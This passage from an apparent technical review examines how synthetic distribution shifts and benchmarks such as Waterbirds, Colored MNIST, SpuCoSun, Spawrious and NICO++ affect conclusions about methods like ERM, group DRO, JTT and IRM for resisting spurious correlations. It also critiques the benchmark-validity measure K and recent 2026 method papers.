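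ERM's score is much harder to interpret, because 79.40% is barely better than a constant answer would score. Always answering "landbird" would be right on both colours for 4,510 of the 5,794 birds, or 77.8%. In a separate experiment with uncorrelated training data, Guan found that ERM classified nearly all landbirds correctly but only about 10% of waterbirds. Those rates imply a total of about 80%, almost exactly its score in the paired test. Most of ERM's errors therefore probably came from classifying waterbirds as landbirds whatever the colour, not from relying on the colour.

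Group DRO leads ERM by 16.4 points even when colour and label are uncorrelated and there is no spurious correlation to resist. If its advantage came from resisting colour, the lead should grow with the correlation, but at 90% correlation it is 15.6 points. From no correlation to 90%, ERM's score fell by 10.7 points and group DRO's by 11.5. These drops are not a fair comparison of how much the two methods rely on colour, because a network that gives nearly the same answer to every input can show little reliance on colour.

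With no correlation, the two groups within each class are the same size, so giving small groups more weight amounts to giving waterbirds more weight. A fairer baseline would be ERM with balanced classes. Hill and colleagues note that some ways of balancing can substantially lower worst-group accuracy, so it would be worth trying more than one. Guan's paired results should also be split by class, with separate counts for birds the model classifies correctly on both colours, only on the matching colour, only on the other colour, and on neither. This would make it obvious if the model gave every bird the same answer, and the counts for birds classified correctly on only one colour would directly measure the effect of colour.

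The difference in code may matter as much as the difference in method. Guan ran group DRO with the code released by its inventors but wrote the ERM program in TensorFlow, and does not report whether both networks started from the same pretrained weights. The ERM program is suspect because it got about 10% of waterbirds right on plain colours. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on birds with no correlation between bird and background, and got 91.9% on the worst group using real scenes, which should be harder than plain colours.

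Isolating the effect of the loss would require running ERM and group DRO in the same program, with the same starting weights, image processing, number of updates and tuning effort. Refitting the last layer of both networks would also help explain why ERM is less accurate on waterbirds. If ERM's accuracy then rose to group DRO's level, ERM had already learned the features, and its old last layer had favoured the larger class. If it stayed low, ERM had failed to learn the features, which would point to the starting weights or the training program as the cause.

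The training data included all four groups of bird and colour at every level of correlation, although the thesis presents its tests as out-of-domain. Even at 90%, about 110 waterbirds on green remained in training after Guan set aside a fifth of the pictures for validation. The test sets contained the same groups in new proportions, which is the situation group DRO is designed for, so the results can't show how group DRO would behave on a combination absent from training.

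One could delete waterbirds on green from the training and validation sets, then test the network on every pair of pictures showing the same bird on blue and on green. Comparing it with a second network, trained with those pictures left in but on the same total number of waterbirds, would show how much accuracy depends on having seen the combination. The pairs would show whether the network recognises a waterbird on blue but not on green. If it recognised the bird on both, the test would still not show whether it relied on the bird's shape, its size or the outline of the cut-out, since all of these stay the same when the colour changes.

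## What a single synthetic shift cannot show

The plain green and blue backgrounds in Guan's thesis are one of many synthetic shifts an experimenter could make. The experimenter chooses which cue predicts the label, how easy the cue is to learn, how strong the correlation is, how many classes and groups there are, how many labels are wrong, and which data to test on. Each choice can change the conclusion about a method.

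### The cue and the strength of its correlation

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven methods meant to generalise to new domains, including group DRO, IRM and VREx. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained on patients from three US regions and tested on a fourth, the South. On the original records, ERM did no worse for being trained without southern patients. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.879, compared with 0.878 when southern patients were added to the training data.

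They then added a spurious cue, an extra column that copied the outcome with some errors. In the test region, the column was wrong for 90% of patients. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for three strengths of the correlation.

| Patients whose column matches the outcome, by training region | ERM | Group DRO | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
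| 80%, 90% and 100% | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.400 |
| 60%, 70% and 80% | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.872 |

The gains over ERM were significant only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, the best method did worse than guessing and scored less than half of what ERM had achieved without the column. The smaller leads in the other two rows are within the noise, especially since the table's last column shows the best of seven attempts.

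The choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. With settings chosen on patients for whom the column was correct half the time, ERM's score at the strongest correlation rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method reached 0.733.

The advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used a different cue, dropping patients from the same records so that gender predicted death. In one training region, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the women died, while in the test region 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. ERM scored 0.766 without gender as an input and 0.652 with it. No method consistently beat it in either case, although this correlation was also strong. A paper that used only the extra column could therefore report a significant gain from these methods that a paper using only gender might not find.

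The methods also failed to beat ERM consistently on chest X-rays from a new hospital, with no synthetic cue added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that synthetic cues are unusually simple, often a single variable that the model should ignore. An experimenter can also make the training domains differ as much as a method needs. When Zhang and colleagues added noise correlated with the outcome to patients' recorded weight, making the regions differ more raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556, whereas the best of the other methods reached only 0.440 with the smaller differences.

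### The test domain

Colored MNIST is the standard synthetic test for methods such as IRM. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a rule based only on shape can't exceed 75% accuracy. Each digit then gets one of two colours. The colour matches the label for 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, where the correlation is reversed. Researchers train on two domains and test on the remaining one.

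*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports percentage accuracy on each test domain separately. Its proposed method, TCRI, tries to separate features that are stable across domains from those that are not. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) adjusts the model to each test domain.

| Method | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% | Average |
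|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| IRM | 72.4 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.7 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 51.8 |
| ARM | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 |
| TCRI | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

ARM and TCRI differ by only 0.3 points in average accuracy but by 43 points in the reversed domain. ARM's lead over ERM comes almost entirely from the first domain, where ARM must be using colour because its 81.9% accuracy is above the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone.

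Only the reversed domain tests whether a method resists a spurious correlation, so the average over the three domains mixes two easy tests with one hard one. When the first domain is the test, the training data combines the 80% and 10% domains, and colour matches the label in about 45% of training pictures. When the second domain is the test, the figure is 50%. ERM does well in both cases because colour is of little or no use as a cue. When the reversed domain is the test, colour matches 85% of training labels and predicts them better than shape does.

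Worst-domain accuracy is a better summary, but it can also mislead. A classifier that always gave the same answer would get about 50% in every domain, 40 points above ERM's worst. TCRI's 53.0% is only slightly above that baseline and far below 75%. Salaudeen and Koyejo also chose TCRI's settings using a measure of independence between its two sets of features, which the other methods don't have. When they instead chose settings using labelled data from the test domain, IRM reached 51.0% in the reversed domain and ERM 26.5%.

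### Label noise

The proportion of flipped labels in Colored MNIST helps determine which cue ordinary training will favour. Colour matches 85% of training labels, so when shape and colour disagree, an ideal classifier follows colour if more than 15% of labels are flipped and shape if fewer are. Its accuracy in the reversed domain would be 90% with 10% of labels flipped, but 10% with 20% flipped. When Zhang and colleagues varied this proportion, accuracy did drop markedly above 15%. With settings chosen on the training domains, no method was significantly better than ERM at any proportion of flipped labels.

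Label noise can also make a method look more useful in synthetic experiments than it is on natural data. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) show that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious correlations when training data is limited. Domain generalization methods were more robust to the noise, which helped them in synthetic experiments, but they did not reliably outperform ERM on real datasets. Qiao and Low conjecture that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice.

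If researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie near a rising line. This pattern, which Miller and colleagues described in 2021, is called accuracy on the line. Where it holds, the model that does best on held-out data from the training distribution is usually the best choice for the shifted data. But label noise can reverse this relation, so that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted data.

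Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that higher accuracy on the training distribution can go with lower accuracy after a shift. They trained networks of different widths on a version of Colored MNIST until each fitted every training label. With little label noise, networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate after the shift, but with more noise they were less accurate after the shift.

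The same reversal appeared in about 400 models trained to recognise objects in satellite images, where 90% of training images followed a link between the object and the region of the world. Label noise was added with probability 0.5.

| Training | Relation between accuracy before and after the shift |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, fitted perfectly | Positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted perfectly | Negative |
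| Noisy labels, not fitted perfectly | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no spurious correlation | Almost none |

In this experiment the reversal required all three ingredients: noisy labels, a network that memorises them and a spurious correlation.

The likely mechanism is that core features can't explain a wrong label, so to fit a digit 3 labelled as a high number, the network has to use something else about that picture. Each memorised label adds weight to irrelevant features. This extra weight does little harm while the data stays the same, but if a shift changes many of those features, their combined effect can outweigh the core feature.

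Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it puts weights of size between τ and M on k irrelevant features. Let C be the highest score it gives to any point on the positive side before the shift. The shift moves each irrelevant feature by a random amount with spread σ, and γ measures how far the average movement goes against the classifier's weights. The average score then falls by at least kτγ, and if this exceeds C, a point that was on the positive side ends up on the negative side with probability

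$$P\;\ge\;1-\exp\left(-\frac{(k\tau\gamma-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

The score falls in proportion to k, the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, while its random variation grows only with the square root of k. An error therefore becomes more likely as k increases.

In a simulation with 20% of labels flipped, more training data raised accuracy on unshifted data but lowered it on shifted data. Sanyal and colleagues chose this shift after training to push each irrelevant feature against the trained classifier's weight on it, so it was a worst case. The experiments on digits and satellite images are better evidence because their test data did not depend on the trained model.

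A comparison of network sizes on a heavily noisy dataset could therefore favour the network that fits the training distribution worst, but with clean labels it favours the one that fits best. Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out training data would work with clean labels but select the wrong network on the noisy dataset.

### How quickly a network learns the cue

JTT relies on a network's early mistakes, so it works best if the network learns the cue very quickly. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested the case where the network learns the cue more slowly.

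The SpuCoSun dataset has four classes of scene, such as recreational and residential. An image generator adds an object to each picture, and in training the type of object matches the scene 98.5% of the time. The dataset has a fast and a slow version, which differ only in how varied these objects are. Recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball in the fast version. In the slow version they usually contain a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the cue takes longer to learn. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. SPARE and EIIL, like JTT, infer the groups from an early model. The last row is the average of three methods that use group labels for the training pictures.

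| Method | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Methods given group labels | 65.0 | 67.7 |

JTT comes within two points of the methods that use group labels when the cue is fast, but falls 12 points behind them when it is slow. A test with only the fast cue would therefore suggest that collecting group labels is hardly worth the effort. Joshi and colleagues found that, with the slow cue, methods that infer groups from an early network assign more of the exceptions to the majority group, because that network already relies partly on the scene itself. ERM does better with the slow cue, so a cue that does less harm to ordinary training can be harder for JTT to remove.

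Joshi and colleagues conclude that group inference in general struggles with slow cues. The results for JTT and SPARE support this, but EIIL did no worse with the slow cue than with the fast one. It was also within two points of the average for methods given group labels.

### More classes and groups

SpuCoSun has more classes and groups than Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues also built SpuCoAnimals, with four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups. Averaged over their eight methods other than ERM, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was:

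| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 15 |

SPARE had the highest worst-group accuracy of the nine methods on Waterbirds but came seventh on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. More groups might make mitigation harder, partly because a class then has several small groups and a method can improve on one at the expense of another. In SpuCoSun, Group DRO gave very different weights to equally small groups. This can't happen on Waterbirds, because each class has only one small group.

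The number of classes seemed to matter separately from the number of groups. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have clearly lower average accuracy only on SpuCoAnimals, which has more classes. With more classes, the few exceptions a method upweights may need to be more typical of their class.

Part of the growth in the gap is a statistical effect, because the minimum of 16 noisy measurements tends to be lower than the minimum of four. SpuCoSun has about 250 test pictures per group, so if a method were exactly 70% accurate on every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would still be about 5 points below its average. The datasets also differ in their pictures, cues and pretrained networks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can change the number of classes or groups while keeping everything else the same.

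### Many-to-many correlations

In all these datasets each class has its own cue, whereas a many-to-many correlation links a set of classes to a set of cues. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds of correlation, using generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds.

In the one-to-one version, most training pictures of each breed have that breed's own background, and the rest have a background that all four breeds share. At test, each breed appears on a background that was paired only with another breed in training. These unseen combinations are in the discrete affine hull because the shared background connects every breed to every other background.

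In one many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only in deserts and on mountains, and labradors and corgis only on dirt and in jungles. At test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. A network has to look at the dog to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, but in training the background alone narrows the answer to two breeds. No chain of training combinations connects bulldogs to jungles, so the test combinations are outside the hull. Comparing the two training environments doesn't help. All the bulldogs are in deserts in one and on mountains in the other, but in both, each pair of breeds appears only with its own pair of backgrounds.

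The table shows test accuracy in percent with a pretrained ResNet-50. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 83.8 | 53.1 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 80.0 | 61.0 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 76.2 | 67.8 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 |

Of the six methods Lynch and colleagues tested, IRM was the worst on both easy versions and the best on many-to-many medium. ERM fell from second on many-to-many easy to last on many-to-many medium. These two versions use the same breeds, breed pairs and number of pictures per combination, and differ only in their backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues give no theoretical reason why one should be harder. IRM's win on medium is also hard to attribute to invariance, because the misleading link is the same in both environments.

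Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The errors printed beside the percentages are mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, which is implausibly small for percentage points, so they are probably fractions, equal to 1 to 5 points. The 15-point gap between IRM and ERM on many-to-many medium is probably real.

Lynch and colleagues chose the versions by searching through random pairings of breeds and backgrounds, and set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did. A pairing chosen because ERM did badly on it will tend to make other methods look better by comparison.

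### What synthetic shifts make possible

An advantage of synthetic shifts is that experimenters can change one feature and nothing else. The comparison of fast and slow cues in SpuCoSun was possible only because the added objects were all that changed. In photographs from a new hospital or country, the equipment, the people and the frequency of each label may all change together, so researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

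Experimenters can also make the pairs of pictures that a paired test needs. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every object outlined. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Covering the people while leaving the racket visible changed its answer 63% of the time. This is much more direct evidence that the network relied on people than the gap in detection rates, which could also arise because rackets are harder to see when nobody is holding them.

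Edited pictures can introduce a new cue, however. If every training picture added with a grey box covering a person also contains a racket, a network can learn that grey boxes mean rackets. Plumb and colleagues designed their method, SPIRE, to avoid this where possible by adding edited pictures both with and without the main object.

A third advantage is that an experimenter can sweep the strength of a correlation while holding other choices fixed. Plumb and colleagues did this with 13 pairs of objects from COCO, using real photographs and making only the correlation artificial. For each pair, the task was to detect a main object, and the other object was the spurious cue. Every training set had 2,000 pictures, with each object in half of them. The share of pictures with the spurious object that also contained the main object, p, ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. At p = 0.9 the training set contains:

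| | Spurious object present | Spurious object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Main object present | 900 | 100 |
| Main object absent | 100 | 900 |

At p = 0.5 the two objects are independent, and below 0.5 the presence of the spurious object makes the main one less likely. Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy on a balanced distribution, where the spurious object gives no information about the main one.

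For five of the 13 pairs, accuracy hardly fell as p approached 1, so a strong correlation had not made the network rely on the cue. A mitigation method tested on one of those pairs would have had almost nothing to correct. A network can also rely on a cue without a strong correlation. When a network was trained on all of COCO, hiding the people in a picture often changed its prediction about toothbrushes, although people are no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in other pictures.

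On the other eight pairs, most earlier methods helped only when p was 0.9 or higher. No method made much difference at 0.4 or 0.6. Below 0.5, only one of the five earlier methods helped, and only mildly. SPIRE gave the highest accuracy at 0.2 and below and at 0.8 and above. A paper could therefore recommend most of these methods or dismiss nearly all of them, depending on whether it tested only p = 0.95 or only p = 0.1.

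A curve also separates a method's general advantage from its resistance to the cue. On Guan's birds, for example, Group DRO outperformed ERM even with no correlation. If two methods score the same at p = 0.5 and then diverge as p rises, the difference is much more likely to come from the cue. The curve also shows where they begin to diverge, so a developer who can estimate the correlation in their own data can look at the part of the curve that applies to it.

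The last step of the sweep matters most for unseen groups. At p = 0.975 there are still 25 pictures of each mismatched kind, and those groups disappear only at p = 1. A curve that ends just before p = 1 could miss a drop like the one in group DRO's performance when it is trained on Waterbirds without the mismatched pictures, so a sweep meant to test performance on unseen groups has to include p = 1.

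Even a full curve measures performance on only one kind of cue. Feature splitting had the best average accuracy of the earlier methods over the sweep, but it brought no improvement when Plumb and colleagues used it against 29 patterns that a network had learned from all of COCO. Method rankings can also differ between benchmarks, which is the main problem examined in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024).

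## Whether benchmarks agree on which methods work

Researchers often recommend a method because it does well on several benchmarks. That makes sense only if the benchmarks rank methods in roughly the same order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for about 20 methods. For each pair of benchmarks, they correlated the methods' scores on one with their scores on the other. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++. DFR, for example, ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

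Bell and colleagues argue that saturation doesn't explain this, because scores vary about as much between methods on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8). But noise also makes scores vary, and the worst group in NICO++ seems to contain only about a dozen images, so DFR's low rank there may be largely due to chance.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

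- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

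*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ERM often performs best on popular generalisation benchmarks because their test data contains no harmful shift in a spurious correlation. This argument is close to the first requirement.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use a number, K, meant to capture how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

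$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here X_WG is the set of pictures in the worst test group, and Y_WG is the set of their correct labels. M_ERM is a network trained in the ordinary way. M_RW is the same network trained with reweighting, which penalises use of the spurious attribute. Each P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels.

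The published values of K are so small that the log-probabilities must be averages per picture. K is then ERM's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's. On Waterbirds, K is 1.32, so the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as ERM does. Reweighting makes almost no difference if K is near zero and increases the loss if K is negative.

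The usual measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between label and attribute, which depends only on how often they occur together. K also depends on how easily the network learns the label and the attribute. Bell and colleagues built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so all three have the same mutual information. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the other dataset contains photographs from Asia and Europe, labelled as animal or plant. K is 1.32 for Citybirds but only 0.22 for animals and plants, because the network can hardly distinguish photographs from the two continents.

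K passed several other checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA and when they added noise to the birds in Waterbirds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

### Which benchmarks pass

To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K. A benchmark passes if agreement falls as the difference grows. Its validity score is the steepness of that fall, so Waterbirds' score of 0.41 means that the correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

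| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Convergent validity | Best method and its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.2 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | −0.04 | Group DRO, 75.6 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | about 0.3 | Focal loss, 37.8 |

(LISA trains on blends of examples, CRT retrains the last layer on balanced classes, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the network finds hard.)

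Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, but the best method can still differ between two sets of results on the same benchmark. On Waterbirds, LISA is best here, while DFR was best in the scores from Yang and colleagues.

NICO++ also counts as valid, but its K is 1.79 lower than Waterbirds'. At a slope of 0.41, that difference alone would lower the correlation between the two benchmarks by about 0.73, so their disagreement is expected on this account. NICO++ has a negative K because the reweighted model did worse than ERM on the worst group.

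ImageNetBG, the closest of Yang and colleagues' datasets to a test on new backgrounds, fails all three requirements. But the version Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. Similar accuracy across classes doesn't show that ERM performs well on every background. And if the classes are about equally common, reweighting them changes almost nothing, so K would be near zero no matter how much the network relied on backgrounds.

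The verdict on MultiNLI has even less support. MultiNLI comfortably meets the first two requirements and fails only the third. Elsewhere in the paper, Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between the ResNet used for images and the BERT used for text, and they exclude CivilComments from a later test for that reason. MultiNLI's validity score depends on such comparisons, because CivilComments is the only other text benchmark.

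Convergent validity also follows partly from how K is defined. K measures how much reweighting improves on ERM, and both are among the methods being ranked, so two benchmarks with a similar K will tend to agree at least on whether methods that rebalance the data beat ERM. Because many of the methods rebalance the data in some way, this alone could account for much of the convergent validity.

### Choosing a method by the closest K

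Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets as if it were new. They compared the chosen method with group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects, grouped by world region.

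| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
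| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |

Bell and colleagues count five successes out of eight for the closest benchmark. One of the five is a tie on NICO++, where the closest benchmark also pointed to resampling. In the other four, the lead over the next best choice was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The worst group in the Waterbirds test set has 642 pictures, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. Even the largest of these leads is therefore weak evidence.

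The one large difference goes the other way. On MetaShift, the closest benchmark led to a method that scored 7.7 points below resampling. "Closest" was not very close in that case, with K at 0.18 for MetaShift and 0.80 for Colored MNIST. Averaged over the eight datasets, the closest benchmark's method scored 71.8%, group DRO 71.5% and resampling 72.3%. Always using resampling would have been simpler and slightly better. (The two averages gave the same method for every dataset, which suggests that they included the dataset under test. That would favour them a little.)

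Following this kind of advice can lower accuracy even under ideal conditions. Citybirds has the same birds, group sizes and K as Waterbirds, but the method that did best on Waterbirds scored 2 points below the best method when both were tested on Citybirds, and about 1 point below group DRO.

### K when a group is missing

To compute K, a developer needs group labels for the training set and labelled test examples from the worst group. A developer who has both could run the candidate methods and compare them directly. If nobody has seen the worst group yet, K can't be computed in advance.

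K can be misleading even when examples of the unseen group are available. Under complete correlation on Waterbirds, only the two matched groups remain, so reweighting gives each waterbird about 3.3 times the weight of a landbird. This only balances the classes, and both models can still classify by background. K could then be close to zero even though the spurious correlation causes all of the difficulty.

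When one combination is missing, K might depend on which one it is. In Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, group DRO did better than ERM when waterbirds on land were missing, but worse when landbirds on water were missing. If reweighting behaves like group DRO, K would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

The same problem affects Group DRO, reweighting, resampling and CRT, which Bell and colleagues found most dependable, with high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks. All four methods rebalance groups or classes, and most of the benchmarks include every group in the training data. Their consistency is therefore useful evidence of how they perform on rare groups, but provides little evidence of how they perform on groups absent from training.

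Two good benchmarks can disagree because they test different things. The NICO++ training set lacks some combinations, while Waterbirds includes all of its combinations in training, so a method might do well on one and badly on the other. One number can't capture every such difference. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that methods that use groups are better suited to spurious signals that are simple and shift strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, than to subtle signals spread over many features. The amount of data matters too. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, IRM beat ERM by 3 points with 500 training examples and by 1 point with 2,000.

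### What method papers of 2026 test on

Two years after Bell and colleagues' paper, researchers still test new methods on mostly the same datasets, usually with every group in training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists its training counts, and no group is empty. The smallest groups are in a five-class version of Colored MNIST, with about 13 images for each mismatched combination of class and colour.

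Its fifth dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a network may learn that a patch means "benign". The dataset splits benign lesions into those with and without patches but puts all malignant lesions in one group. The results therefore can't show how often a network misses a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which is the most dangerous mistake this shortcut could cause.

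*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also uses Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with every group present in training. Its Waterbirds validation set contains 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard one, so developers can have very different numbers of validation examples from a group even when two tests share a name.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* calls validation data with entirely missing groups an open challenge. Its results also show that good methods now score about the same on the standard test. On ordinary Waterbirds, its method scored 90.9% and KNN-RAD scored 91.0%. With 30% of the training labels flipped, its method scored 85.3% and KNN-RAD scored 68.9%.

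Three other papers include a test in which some group is missing from the labelled training data, each in a different way. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses generated images to fill out the rare parts of a training set. Its versions of Waterbirds and CelebA keep all their groups, but in its version of MetaShift the training cats appear with sofas and beds, the training dogs with benches and bikes, and all the test animals with shelves. SAGE scored 79.1% on the worst group, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 73.5% for the best earlier method without group labels. This tests an attribute value missing from the labelled training data, but SAGE's image generator and the encoder that sorts its training images both learned from large image collections that probably included pets near shelves. SAGE's 79.1% is also not comparable with the best score of 80.0% on the MetaShift that Bell and colleagues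 used, because that version separates indoor from outdoor images.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) trains on slides of lymph node tissue in which hospital and tumour label are completely correlated. The test set contains every combination of hospital and label equally often, including those absent from training. In its other two datasets for correcting a biased network, the correlation is 98%.

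*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) removes the 56 waterbirds on land from the labelled training data but still trains on them without labels. The optimal transport paper therefore overstates the case when it cites this work as an example of groups "entirely absent from the training distribution". The test set appears to contain only waterbirds on land, since it has 642 pictures, exactly the size of that group in the original test set. If so, always answering "waterbird" would score 100%.

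Scores copied from earlier papers make all these comparisons less reliable. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* takes all its group DRO scores from earlier work, and Luo and colleagues take most of their baselines from published reports. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found large gaps between its own worst-group accuracies and published ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, partly because it refitted only the last layer and pooled its evaluation data differently. Although an appendix includes them, its main analysis also leaves out 33 of 200 runs whose worst-group accuracy was too low, which a developer who trains a model only once can't do so easily.

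All seven of these papers use CelebA. Bell and colleagues had argued that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark, because linking hair colour to a binary gender label reinforces views that could harm people who don't fit that binary.

### Newer comparisons of methods

Two benchmark studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about rebalancing. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The best methods combined oversampling of rare groups with a penalty that makes the network represent the label and the spurious attribute separately, and they beat oversampling alone. The networks' representations also differed in ways that did not show up in their accuracy, so methods with equal benchmark scores may have learned different representations.

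Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that methods based on explaining a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Their datasets are much smaller. Four of the five have only 800 training and 200 validation images. At 98% correlation, each mismatched group has 8 training images and 2 validation images, so one validation image changes the group's validation accuracy by 50 points. DFR balances its data by shrinking every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves it very little to train on here. They also applied group DRO only to networks that had already learned the spurious correlation, instead of training with it from the start.

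The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It edits each picture until the network's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, and the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This can create examples of a group that has none, and Bender and colleagues found earlier that it still helps under complete correlation. But the teacher must already be able to label the pictures correctly. In large experiments it is usually a second network without the bias, which gives the method information that group DRO and DFR don't get.

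Delzer and Bender did not test groups unseen in training. Group DRO and DFR need examples of every group, so Delzer and Bender included some from each. Two of the other methods they compared had originally been tested with one group empty, and they added examples to that group so that all the methods could run.
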